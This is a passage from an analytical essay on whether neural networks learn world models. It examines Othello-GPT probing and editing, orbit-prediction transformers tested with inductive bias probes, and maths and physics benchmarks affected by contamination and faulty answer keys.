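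Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with one another instead of training probes to read the board. They fitted a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's and measured how similar the results were. The similarities ranged from 69% to 97%, and they regard this as much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier studies provided.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion well. It used models trained on only 20,000 games. When trained on that many random games, these models still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. If two models are alike before either has learned the rules, their similarity can't show that both represent the board correctly. They may share only easier information, such as which squares are occupied. The editing experiments are better evidence because they test whether particular moves match a particular board.

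### One network, many algorithms

Researchers who use edits to test whether a network follows some algorithm need a mapping that specifies which activations correspond to which step. If they can choose any mapping, many different algorithms will fit.

A small network that receives two bits and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1 can compute its output in more than one way. It might check whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if only the first condition is true. Or it might check whether only the first bit is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either condition is true.

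| Input | At least one | Both | First bit only | Second bit only | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| 0, 1 | yes | no | no | yes | 1 |
| 1, 0 | yes | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 1, 1 | yes | yes | no | no | 0 |

If the network's activations are different for each of the four inputs, a lookup table can translate them into the steps of either algorithm, so a flexible probe will find both. Edits can't distinguish the algorithms either. Suppose the input is 1, 1 and a researcher wants to change "both" from yes to no. Using the lookup table, the researcher can do this by replacing the current activations with those for 1, 0. The output changes to 1, as it should under the first algorithm. The same replacement can also serve to change "first bit only" from no to yes, which should change the output to 1 under the second algorithm, so the result fits both algorithms.

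Two 2025 studies showed how general this problem is. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues listed all the candidate explanations for small networks that compute functions of this kind. They found that several circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They also fitted flexible mappings to language models with random weights, and the edits produced the predicted result every time, even though the models couldn't do the task.

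One reply is to restrict the mapping, for instance to linear ones, since a linear mapping can't act as a lookup table for millions of Othello positions. Nanda and colleagues used three directions for each square, fitted them to one set of games and tested them on another, so their result holds up fairly well against this objection. Li and colleagues' more flexible probes and edits are more vulnerable to it, although their random-network baseline and use of unreachable positions help.

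But restricting the mapping means assuming something about how networks store information. If a network uses a nonlinear code, linear mappings will miss it, just as the linear black-and-white probe missed the colours. This is the dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title. Testing the mapping on new inputs avoids some of the difficulty because it exposes mappings that have only memorised their examples.

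Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. For some purposes, it may be enough that an explanation predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. That standard is reasonable for steering Othello-GPT, but less satisfactory for learning how the network will behave in untested conditions.

### What the internal board says about understanding

Philosophers disagree about how much understanding this evidence supports. Freeborn thinks it reasonable to conclude that Othello-GPT has a systematic understanding of the game. Beckmann and Queloz make the more qualified claim that it belongs in the middle of three tiers of understanding, because it represents the position and updates that representation during a game. At the lowest tier, a network connects different appearances of the same thing, such as descriptions and pictures of one bridge. At the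 middle tier, it represents facts about the state of the world. At the highest, it has the principled understanding that they find in networks trained on modular addition.

Beckmann and Queloz consider an objection based on climate models. Jet streams emerge in such a model even if no variable stands for them, and a classifier could find them in the model's numbers, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz give three reasons to treat Othello-GPT differently. Linear probes can read its internal board, edits to that board change its moves, and the probe directions for neighbouring squares are close together, so a two-dimensional plot of them resembles the board's grid.

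The grid is the weakest of these reasons. Li and colleagues found a fainter version of it with a random network, and neighbouring discs may often have the same colour, which could make the probes for them similar whatever the network does. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the network uses this layout. The edits are more persuasive, since many philosophers hold that an internal state represents something only if it helps to cause the system's successful behaviour. But the edits may not fully answer the objection. Changing the winds in a jet stream would also alter a climate model's forecast, and a weighted sum of wind speeds could probably detect the jet stream. Anyone who denies that the climate model understands jet streams therefore needs a further condition for understanding, and Othello-GPT might not meet it.

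Beckmann and Queloz also stress that good mechanisms coexist with crude ones. They compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. In research they cite on logical arguments, models contained a circuit that processed the logical form correctly, but circuits that responded to the plausibility of the statements could override it. To justify trusting a network's answers, we therefore need to know both that it contains a good mechanism and how often that mechanism determines the output.

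Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, accepts that Othello-GPT has a board representation and uses it, and examines what else follows. Two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same method for finding routes will give identical answers to every question about that map. But if both then receive reports about the connections between six places in a new environment, one might draw a new map while the other keeps using the old one. Questions about the original map could not have revealed this difference, so even perfect use of a map doesn't show that a system can make one.

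Applied to Othello, the argument supports the claim that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, including in games that nobody has tested. It doesn't support the claim that the finished network can work out the rules of another game from examples. Training did produce a board representation from examples, but it used an algorithm that adjusted the weights, and the finished network runs without that algorithm. The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello study as evidence that language models build world models and, to some extent, understand the world. Wu thinks this fairly describes what the network does with its board, but isn't evidence that it could learn a new game.

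Beckmann and Queloz would largely agree. They distinguish crystallised understanding, which a network acquires in training and then applies, from fluid understanding, which lets it discover a new principle during use. More probes of Othello-GPT's board could strengthen the case for crystallised understanding, but evidence of fluid understanding would have to come from games with unfamiliar rules. Researchers have also retrained Othello models on new tasks, which tests whether the internal board helps them learn anything else.

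## Planetary orbits: testing what a model carries over to new tasks

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His rules predicted where planets would be but didn't explain why. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls each planet towards the Sun, and his laws also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits learns Newtonian mechanics. They retrained it on new tasks, because a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to learn anything that follows from it.

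### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that the network worked with symbols, as a language model does. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict each position from the earlier ones.

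The network predicted orbits well in new solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. Repeating a planet's last position would also score high, about 0.998, because planets move little between observations. But the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position, and still about 1,000 times smaller when the network predicted 100 steps ahead.

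### The inductive bias probe

The *inductive bias probe* starts from a proposed *state*, the facts about an input that should matter. For an orbit, these are the masses and the relative positions and velocities. The researchers create many small datasets whose outputs depend only on the state, retrain (or *fine-tune*) a separate copy of the network on each, and examine its predictions for other inputs. A small dataset doesn't determine the right answer for those inputs. But if the network has learned the state, each copy should make similar predictions for inputs in the same state, and the copies should often make different predictions for inputs in different states.

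This is easiest to follow with another of their tasks, in which a marker moves along a short row of positions. It starts at position 1, and the moves are right (R), left (L) and stay (S). The network receives a list of moves, and the state is the marker's current position. Each small dataset gives every position a random label, 0 or 1. Two measures summarise the results:

R-IB = average of match(x, x′) over pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′)

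D-IB = 1 − average of match(x, x′) over pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

Here φ(x) is the state of input x, and match(x, x′) is 1 if a retrained copy gives x and x′ the same label and 0 otherwise. The averages cover all the datasets. R-IB measures how often the copies give the same label to two inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures how often they give different labels to two inputs in different states.

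Take the four inputs R, RS, RR and RRS. The first two end at position 2 and the others at position 3. Suppose each dataset contains only the labels for R and RRS. The table gives the predictions of three possible learners for the four inputs, in that order:

| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Follows the position | Follows the last move | Ignores the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
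| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| **R-IB** | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **D-IB** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The learner that follows the position has a D-IB of only 0.5 because two positions receive the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The three pairs of scores in this example become 1 and 1, 0 and 0.5, and 1 and 0. A learner that guessed at random would score 0 on R-IB and 1 on D-IB, so neither score is very informative without the other.

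With five positions, every trained network always chose a legal next move, but the transformer scored only 0.483 on R-IB and 0.677 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory along the sequence, scored 0.782 and 0.921.

Orbital states vary continuously, so the researchers adapted the method. They built 100 datasets of 100 examples, and in each dataset the output was a weighted sum of the six numbers in the state. They then compared the retrained transformers with a simple model that received the true state. The transformers often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

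### Five formulas for gravity

Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the planets of our solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force poorly at the other points. A model that received the true state and averaged the forces from the two most similar examples did well.

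Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems. They used *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions:

| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
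| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't include the distance. For the model with the true state, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

The results show that the network's predictions didn't follow Newton's law, and probably didn't follow any other short law either. Vafa and colleagues go further and conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That goes too far, because all five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, it never exceeds 0.001 in these simulations, and the second formula gives 0.54030 for every planet, which means the search that produced it found almost no pattern.

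The comparison also favoured the other model because it was given the masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the transformer could hardly have inferred that mass from the positions. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two correct forces from every test system in the training data. They also trained a new transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both visibly move. This time the search found m₁/e^r. In that formula the force weakens with distance, but moving from 10 to 20 times the Earth's distance from the Sun reduces it by a factor of about 22,000, compared with 4 under Newton's law.

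They also ran a small test on three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the pattern could be found from the data. In the sample prompt, multiplying either of the printed forces by the squared distance gives about 0.0212, so at the last position, where the squared distance is 656, the answer should be about 0.000032. All three models date from 2025, so the test provides little evidence about current ones.

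### Does the Othello board carry over?

Editing experiments had shown that Othello-GPT uses an internal board to choose its moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether similar networks, trained on 20 million games, would also use the board to learn something new. They gave each board position a random label and fine-tuned the networks on 100 examples at a time:

| Transformer | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
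| Trained only on the small datasets | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello games first | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Pretraining on Othello left R-IB unchanged and made D-IB worse. The researchers suspected that the pretrained networks were grouping boards by which next moves are legal, since pretraining had only required them to predict legal moves. They therefore split the pairs of different boards by whether both boards had the same legal moves. The pretrained transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones, and the other four types of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a different network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

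This is a plausible proxy, but two boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike in other ways, and the probe penalises a network for treating similar boards similarly. The researchers used only openings made up of the same ten moves in different orders, so that networks couldn't succeed just by recognising reordered moves. Many of the boards must therefore have differed by only a few discs. A network with an accurate internal board could reasonably predict the same label for two nearly identical boards, which lowers its D-IB when the labels are random.

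The networks' results on more natural tasks support this objection. The researchers fine-tuned them to report which colour had more discs on the whole board, which side of the board held more of Black's discs, and whether Black held more of the edge. Pretraining on Othello improved all five types of network on all three tasks. The transformer's accuracy on the first task was 95.6% with pretraining and 75.4% without it, although the version without pretraining had ranked higher on the probe.

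Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better probe scores transfer better, but they report the correlations without their signs. They summarise the probe by the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB). The correlations between this ratio and accuracy, calculated from their published scores for all ten networks, are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for the three tasks, so networks with better ratios transferred worse. One untrained network strongly affects these correlations because its nearly random answers gave it a D-IB of 0.990, but they stay negative without it. The probe therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether a network can use the Othello board for a new purpose.

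The scores also depend on how much fine-tuning data the network receives. As the number of examples rose from 10 to 500, the pretrained transformer's D-IB increased from 0.363 to 0.853, while its R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578. So the probe measures the inductive bias of a network together with a particular way of retraining it.

### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure on orbits partly to the 7,000 bins. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are adjacent in space, but their symbols start out no more alike than any other two. A network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours, and the network in the original set-up didn't learn this well, as a linear readout of position had an R² of only about 0.86.

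The bins also make the force hard to detect. Over a week, the Sun's gravity bends the Earth's path away from a straight line by about 0.0145 times the Earth–Sun distance, which is almost exactly the width of one bin. For Jupiter, the bend is only about 4% of a bin's width. The last few weekly positions therefore contain almost no information about the force on Jupiter, and a network has to use a much longer stretch of the orbit to estimate it.

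Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to correct errors. Continuous coordinates then gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data, when the noise level and the number of bins were each set to their best value.

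Even then, what the network represented depended on how many past positions it could use. Kepler's approach is to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it. Newton's is to calculate the force at the current position and work out how it changes the motion. The researchers used linear probes to look for the quantities each approach needs:

| Quantity | R² with 100 past positions | R² with 2 past positions |
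|---|---|---|
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Force | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The long window produced a Keplerian network and the short one a Newtonian network. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms extend the planet's path in a straight line, and the last adds the bend caused by the force. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately over long periods because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

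The equation is also a reason to be cautious about the 0.999. If the planet's mass is fixed, the force is proportional to a weighted sum of three successive positions, so a linear probe may find it in any network that stores all three precisely enough. This can't be the whole explanation, because the force was harder to read from the network that predicted better. Two positions also don't reveal the star's mass, so a network restricted to two can be this accurate only if that mass is always the same. Such a network could have learned how force depends on distance but not how it depends on the star's mass.

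Liu and colleagues relied on these probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so we don't know whether their Newtonian network would learn to predict forces from a few examples or do better on the inductive bias probe. Their results do show that the earlier failure was specific to a particular combination of coordinates, context window and training, and does not apply to transformers in general.

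Being able to read a quantity from a network doesn't establish that its predictions are right, either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) showed this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* with a simulated pole balancing on a cart. They gave a planning program the exact state but added noise to its predictions of how the state would change. A linear probe could still read the state perfectly, but the predictions and the program's control of the pole got worse. Researchers would have to edit the force inside Liu and colleagues' network, as others edited the board in Othello-GPT, to find out whether the network uses the force to calculate the next position.

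### Does fine-tuning destroy what it is meant to measure?

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it may damage the knowledge that researchers are looking for. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with probes that left the network unchanged. On 50 sets of orbits unlike the training data, they measured how well each method's predictions correlated with the true force:

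| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The network contained much more usable information about the force than the raw coordinates did, but after full fine-tuning its predictions reflected almost none of it. Internò and colleagues found that the units fine-tuning had changed most carried less information about speed and distance than before. They think that because every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, the network was more likely to drop quantities it needed elsewhere.

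That explanation doesn't cover all of the earlier results. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their network to predict the strength of the force, they used thousands of systems with stars of between 0.5 and 5 solar masses, and still found no trace of Newton's law. The new comparison also changes both the method and the data, since the linear probe learned from a varied set of orbits and the fine-tuned network from a narrow one. Fine-tuning on the varied set would separate the two effects.

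The evidence that the unchanged network contains Newton's law is weaker than it appears from the correlation of 0.91. For Venus, the correlation was only about 0.4. The best formula that symbolic regression found for the linear probe's predictions was 0.1/r² plus a sine term. A simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force increase with distance.

Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction. Internò and colleagues trained networks to predict a simulated supernova, but the networks predicted it badly. Linear probes on the unchanged networks reached a correlation of at most about 0.2 with the internal energy, and full fine-tuning raised this to 0.71. The extra training must have taught the network something new, so a good score after fine-tuning does not prove that the network had already learned the concept.

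In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained similar transformers with 7,000 bins, then fine-tuned them on 25 forces from each orbit. They scored the predicted directions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 when the directions match, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The ordinary transformer averaged 0.337 over 16 combinations of planet and time step. A version that used positions relative to the star and also learned during pretraining to predict how its own activations would change averaged 0.544.

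Gravity pulls a planet straight towards its star, and both positions are in the input. Finding the direction therefore requires neither the masses nor the inverse-square law, and a Keplerian network should manage it as easily as a Newtonian one. A score of 0.337 suggests that much of the difficulty lies in how these networks represent space, or in how fine-tuning uses that representation, before Newton's law comes into it. (The improved score comes from a single pretrained network, so another might do better or worse.)

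### Which concept was intended?

Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' gravitational pull on one another and calculated each orbit from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Newton's and Kepler's laws both fit every resulting orbit exactly, so the training data gave no basis for learning one rather than the other. This is underdetermination in which neither candidate is wrong.

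Liu defends the Keplerian network in a blog post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* He points out that people can predict the flight of a ball without knowing any physics, and that their intuitive methods are still valid models of the world. He also describes the original transformer as Keplerian, but the experiments don't show this, because the ellipses appeared in networks with continuous coordinates.

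Whether Kepler's rules count as a proxy depends on what the developers want. The rules are as correct as Newton's laws for predicting these orbits and less sensitive to noise, but they are incomplete for predicting forces. A network that had learned them would still have most of what it needs to predict forces. A planet's acceleration at distance r from its star is 4π²a³/(T²r²), where a is half the length of its elliptical orbit and T is the time it takes to complete one orbit. The network would only have to learn this formula during fine-tuning, but a handful of examples may not be enough.

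A failure to adapt can therefore mean that the network never learned the state, that it learned an equivalent description, or that fine-tuning damaged or failed to use what it had learned. Success is easier to interpret if researchers also give the same examples to an untrained network. Any advantage the pretrained network has must then come from pretraining. A failure matters to developers who plan to fine-tune a network, whatever the cause. To find out what the network had already learned, researchers also need to probe it before fine-tuning.

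To tell whether a network has learned Kepler's ellipses or Newton's laws, researchers need orbits on which the two give different predictions. Liu notes that fitting ellipses works for planetary motion but fails for chaotic systems, while Newton's laws apply to both. For example, three stars of similar mass that orbit one another don't follow fixed ellipses. A network that had learned only to continue ellipses would soon mispredict their motion, but one that calculated the forces between them could still predict the next step.

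## Mathematics questions for language models: variants, unseen problems and what a score measures

The researchers who studied planetary orbits could retrain their network because they had built it. People who use a commercial language model usually can't retrain it or look inside, so they judge it by its answers to *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. One popular benchmark, GSM8K, contains more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only basic arithmetic. The questions have been public since 2021, so a model that gets 95% of them right may be reproducing answers from its training data, although people often take such a score to mean that it can reason mathematically.

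### A phone call at four prices

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 questions that need the same steps as the originals. They also made some questions easier or harder by removing or adding clauses. One question asks what a 60-minute phone call costs at $0.60 a minute, and each version below keeps the conditions of the ones above it:

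| Version | New condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | none | $36 |
| Standard | $0.50 a minute after the first 10 minutes | $31 |
| Harder | $0.30 a minute after the first 25 minutes | $24 |
| Hardest | 25% off any bill above $10 | $18 |

Another set of questions included a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two of the models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Nearly every number in an ordinary school problem matters, so "use every number" is a plausible proxy for working out what the question asks.

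Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
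| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The irrelevant clauses lowered scores the most, even for o1-preview, which did well on questions with the extra conditions. One question gives the current prices of some school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

New names and numbers had a much smaller effect. In the full results, Gemma-7b falls by 24 points and Llama3-8b rises by 14, but both changes are probably copying errors, because each model's score and standard deviation on the new questions are identical to those of its instruction-tuned version.

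### Why the scores fell

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning. They also suggested that some GSM8K questions had leaked into that data, which researchers call *contamination*. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the questions without having memorized their answers, and remembers the answers to a random fifth of them. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% on the originals but 70% on new versions.

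Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the originals than they did on average on the new versions. Because every model answered the same 100 originals, this is weaker evidence of contamination than 21 independent results would be. If the originals happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, nearly all the models would do better on them even without contamination.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new versions tend to contain larger numbers, so the original questions might be easier. To measure this, they added the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. The kiwi question scores about 3.4 with 44 and 58, and would score about 4.6 with 144 and 258. When they retested 20 of the models, only eight did significantly differently on the new versions, and the larger numbers accounted for four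 of those eight differences. A statistically insignificant drop can still be real, but these results don't support a general verdict on how language models reason.

Gemma2-9b's accuracy varied by more than 12 points across the 50 sets of 100 questions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov treated each answer as an independent event with a 79% chance of being correct, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.1 points across such sets. Gemma2-9b's standard deviation was only 3.0 points, so chance is enough to explain the variation.

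Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their drops aren't statistically significant under the coin-toss assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that somebody who understands a question should get it right whatever names it uses, and somebody who doesn't should always get it wrong. This is too strict, since people also make slips. But the objection has some force, because a solver whose answers to simple questions resemble coin tosses isn't applying the right method consistently, even if its scores vary no more than chance predicts.

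### The same questions in 2026

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. Accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which of the added clauses were truly irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed. On those, accuracy fell by at most two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. The post concludes that the models had made a reasonable guess, since somebody who mentions that five kiwis are small may want to leave those five out.

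This probably explains part of the original effect. But because a language model did the filtering, it may have removed the clauses that mislead language models. One rejected clause, about an item being on sale for €12 last month, resembles the remark about last year's prices that misled o1-preview. A careful person would ignore both. Human scores would show which clauses are really ambiguous, but neither study reports any. With only 117 questions, a real drop of three or four points could also go unnoticed.

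Ambiguity can't fully explain the results of the smaller 2024 models either. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave two of them, Llama3-8B and a Phi-3 model, eight worked examples, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution didn't use. The examples should have made it clear that such clauses don't affect the answer, but neither model improved.

A model that passes both tests can't be relying only on remembered answers or on the rule "use every number", but it may still be using a remembered method. The formula 10a + 50b gives the cost of the standard 60-minute call for any two prices a and b, so a model that had memorised it would pass all 50 versions of that question. The templates have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them.

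Problems that nobody had solved provide stronger evidence about current systems. AI agents have now settled the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and a well-known conjecture about percolation, and they can't have memorised proofs that didn't exist. The 2024 drops in scores are therefore no evidence that current systems can't reason mathematically. A system that can prove a theorem could still fail a simple counting problem like the one about kiwis, which would matter to anyone who used it for invoices.

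### Physics problems that nobody had published

Testers can prevent models from remembering answers by using unpublished questions, but outsiders then have to trust that the questions stayed secret. The research group Epoch AI commissioned mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. Branford and Kraft (2026) report in *The Benchmark Trap* that OpenAI funded it, that both organisations concealed this until OpenAI released its o3 model, and that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. This left outsiders with no way to check whether OpenAI had kept the agreement, though none of this shows that OpenAI broke it.

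For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research problems in theoretical physics whose answers, as far as they knew, were not publicly available. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less to solve. Some came from physicists' private notes, but more often a physicist altered a calculation from a recent paper. For example, one paper had solved a problem in a five-dimensional spacetime, and the new question is about a similar problem in four dimensions. To answer it, a model has to work out which equations change, then solve them numerically.

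This does for research physics what the templates did for school problems, since a model that copies the published formula will get the new problem wrong. Two of the five models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, did exactly that on the four-dimensional question. The researchers also gave values for irrelevant quantities as well as relevant ones, so using every number would not have worked either. The table gives the number of correct final answers out of 50:

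| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Removing the models' web access made little difference, although many of the problems depend on formulas from papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. This isn't contamination in the usual sense, because the literature didn't contain the answers and a physicist would also have to know the formulas or look them up. But it does mean that a new problem doesn't necessarily require a new method.

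Even the best models occasionally made the kind of mistake that Mirzadeh and colleagues had in mind. On one problem, Opus 5.5 used the starting values from a related paper instead of the ones given in the question.

The scores are somewhat uncertain because each model attempted the problems only once in each condition. One failure in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, so the researchers can't rule out that the problems leaked. They also don't treat the score as a measure of general research ability. A physicist has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation before there is a problem like these to solve.

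### When the answer key is wrong

The researchers initially marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. The experts then re-examined their own solutions and found subtle errors, and correcting these showed that Astra's answers were right. The wording of two other questions left a convention open, so the key accepts each choice the models made.

The one remaining failure is also debatable. The question gives a curve and asks for an equation that produces it, and none of the five models solved it. The physicist who wrote the question started from the equation, and so had information that the models lacked. The solution also depends on reading the question's terms loosely.

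A strong model's score therefore also depends on whether the answer key is correct. If three answers in a key of 50 are wrong, a perfect solver will score 94%, while a model that makes the same three mistakes as the experts but no others will score 100%. Checking only the answers on which the model and the key disagree corrects cases where a right answer was marked wrong, but misses those where a wrong answer was marked right. A model and an expert are unlikely to give the same wrong answer when answers are long decimals, but they could if both relied on the same faulty formula from a paper.

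This problem grows as models improve. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the strongest of 39 models correctly answered more than 95% of 75 problems in quantum field theory. A model that scores this high makes so few errors that the answer key may contain as many. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks, and concluded that the evaluations were broken and that models were close to the maximum score.

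A correct final number also doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was valid, as *PHYRD* (2026) points out. This benchmark changes an assumption in a piece of published physics, and the model has to recognise which arguments no longer hold and derive a new conclusion. A remembered method helps much less here than in a question where only the price of a phone call changes, because a new assumption can make the formula itself wrong.

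### Languages that exist only in the instructions

In both the school and the physics problems, familiar patterns often lead to the right answer. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) reports on tasks designed so that familiar patterns lead to wrong answers. Its title refers to the claim that language models only reproduce patterns of which words tend to occur together. The researchers described made-up languages in plain English and asked models to write in them, without giving any examples. They ran each task 50 times on five models, including one with and without step-by-step thinking.

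One made-up language consisted of pairs of letters that are rare in English. A model might use these pairs simply because they appeared in the prompt, so a control prompt listed the same pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list:

| Task | GPT-4o | Qwen (thinking) | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English story, no list | 0% | 0% | 0% |
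| English story, with the list | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Story in the new language | 57% | 63% | 71% |

The models used the list mainly when the instructions told them to. Llama, the only model not trained further to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference on the last two tasks.

The hardest tasks were translations between two made-up systems. In one task, the verb endings -qw, -jx and -kz mean past, present and future in the first system, but future, past and present in the second. A model that copies the ending of a past-tense verb puts the verb in the future tense. This task had about 15 such rules. Every model's output was closer to the correct translation than random strings were, which is a low bar. In a second version, the correct output shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with thinking had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o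 0.06, and OLMo and Llama 0.

The best evidence in the study is that Qwen sometimes matched the answer key exactly. A correct translation under so many rules is very hard to produce by accident or by following familiar word patterns. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They conclude that the models sometimes form abstractions based on the meaning of the instructions. They call this an existence proof and don't claim that the models understand as people do. The result counts against an extreme view of language models, but doesn't establish what abstractions the models form or how reliably they use them.

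### Defining a concept and using it

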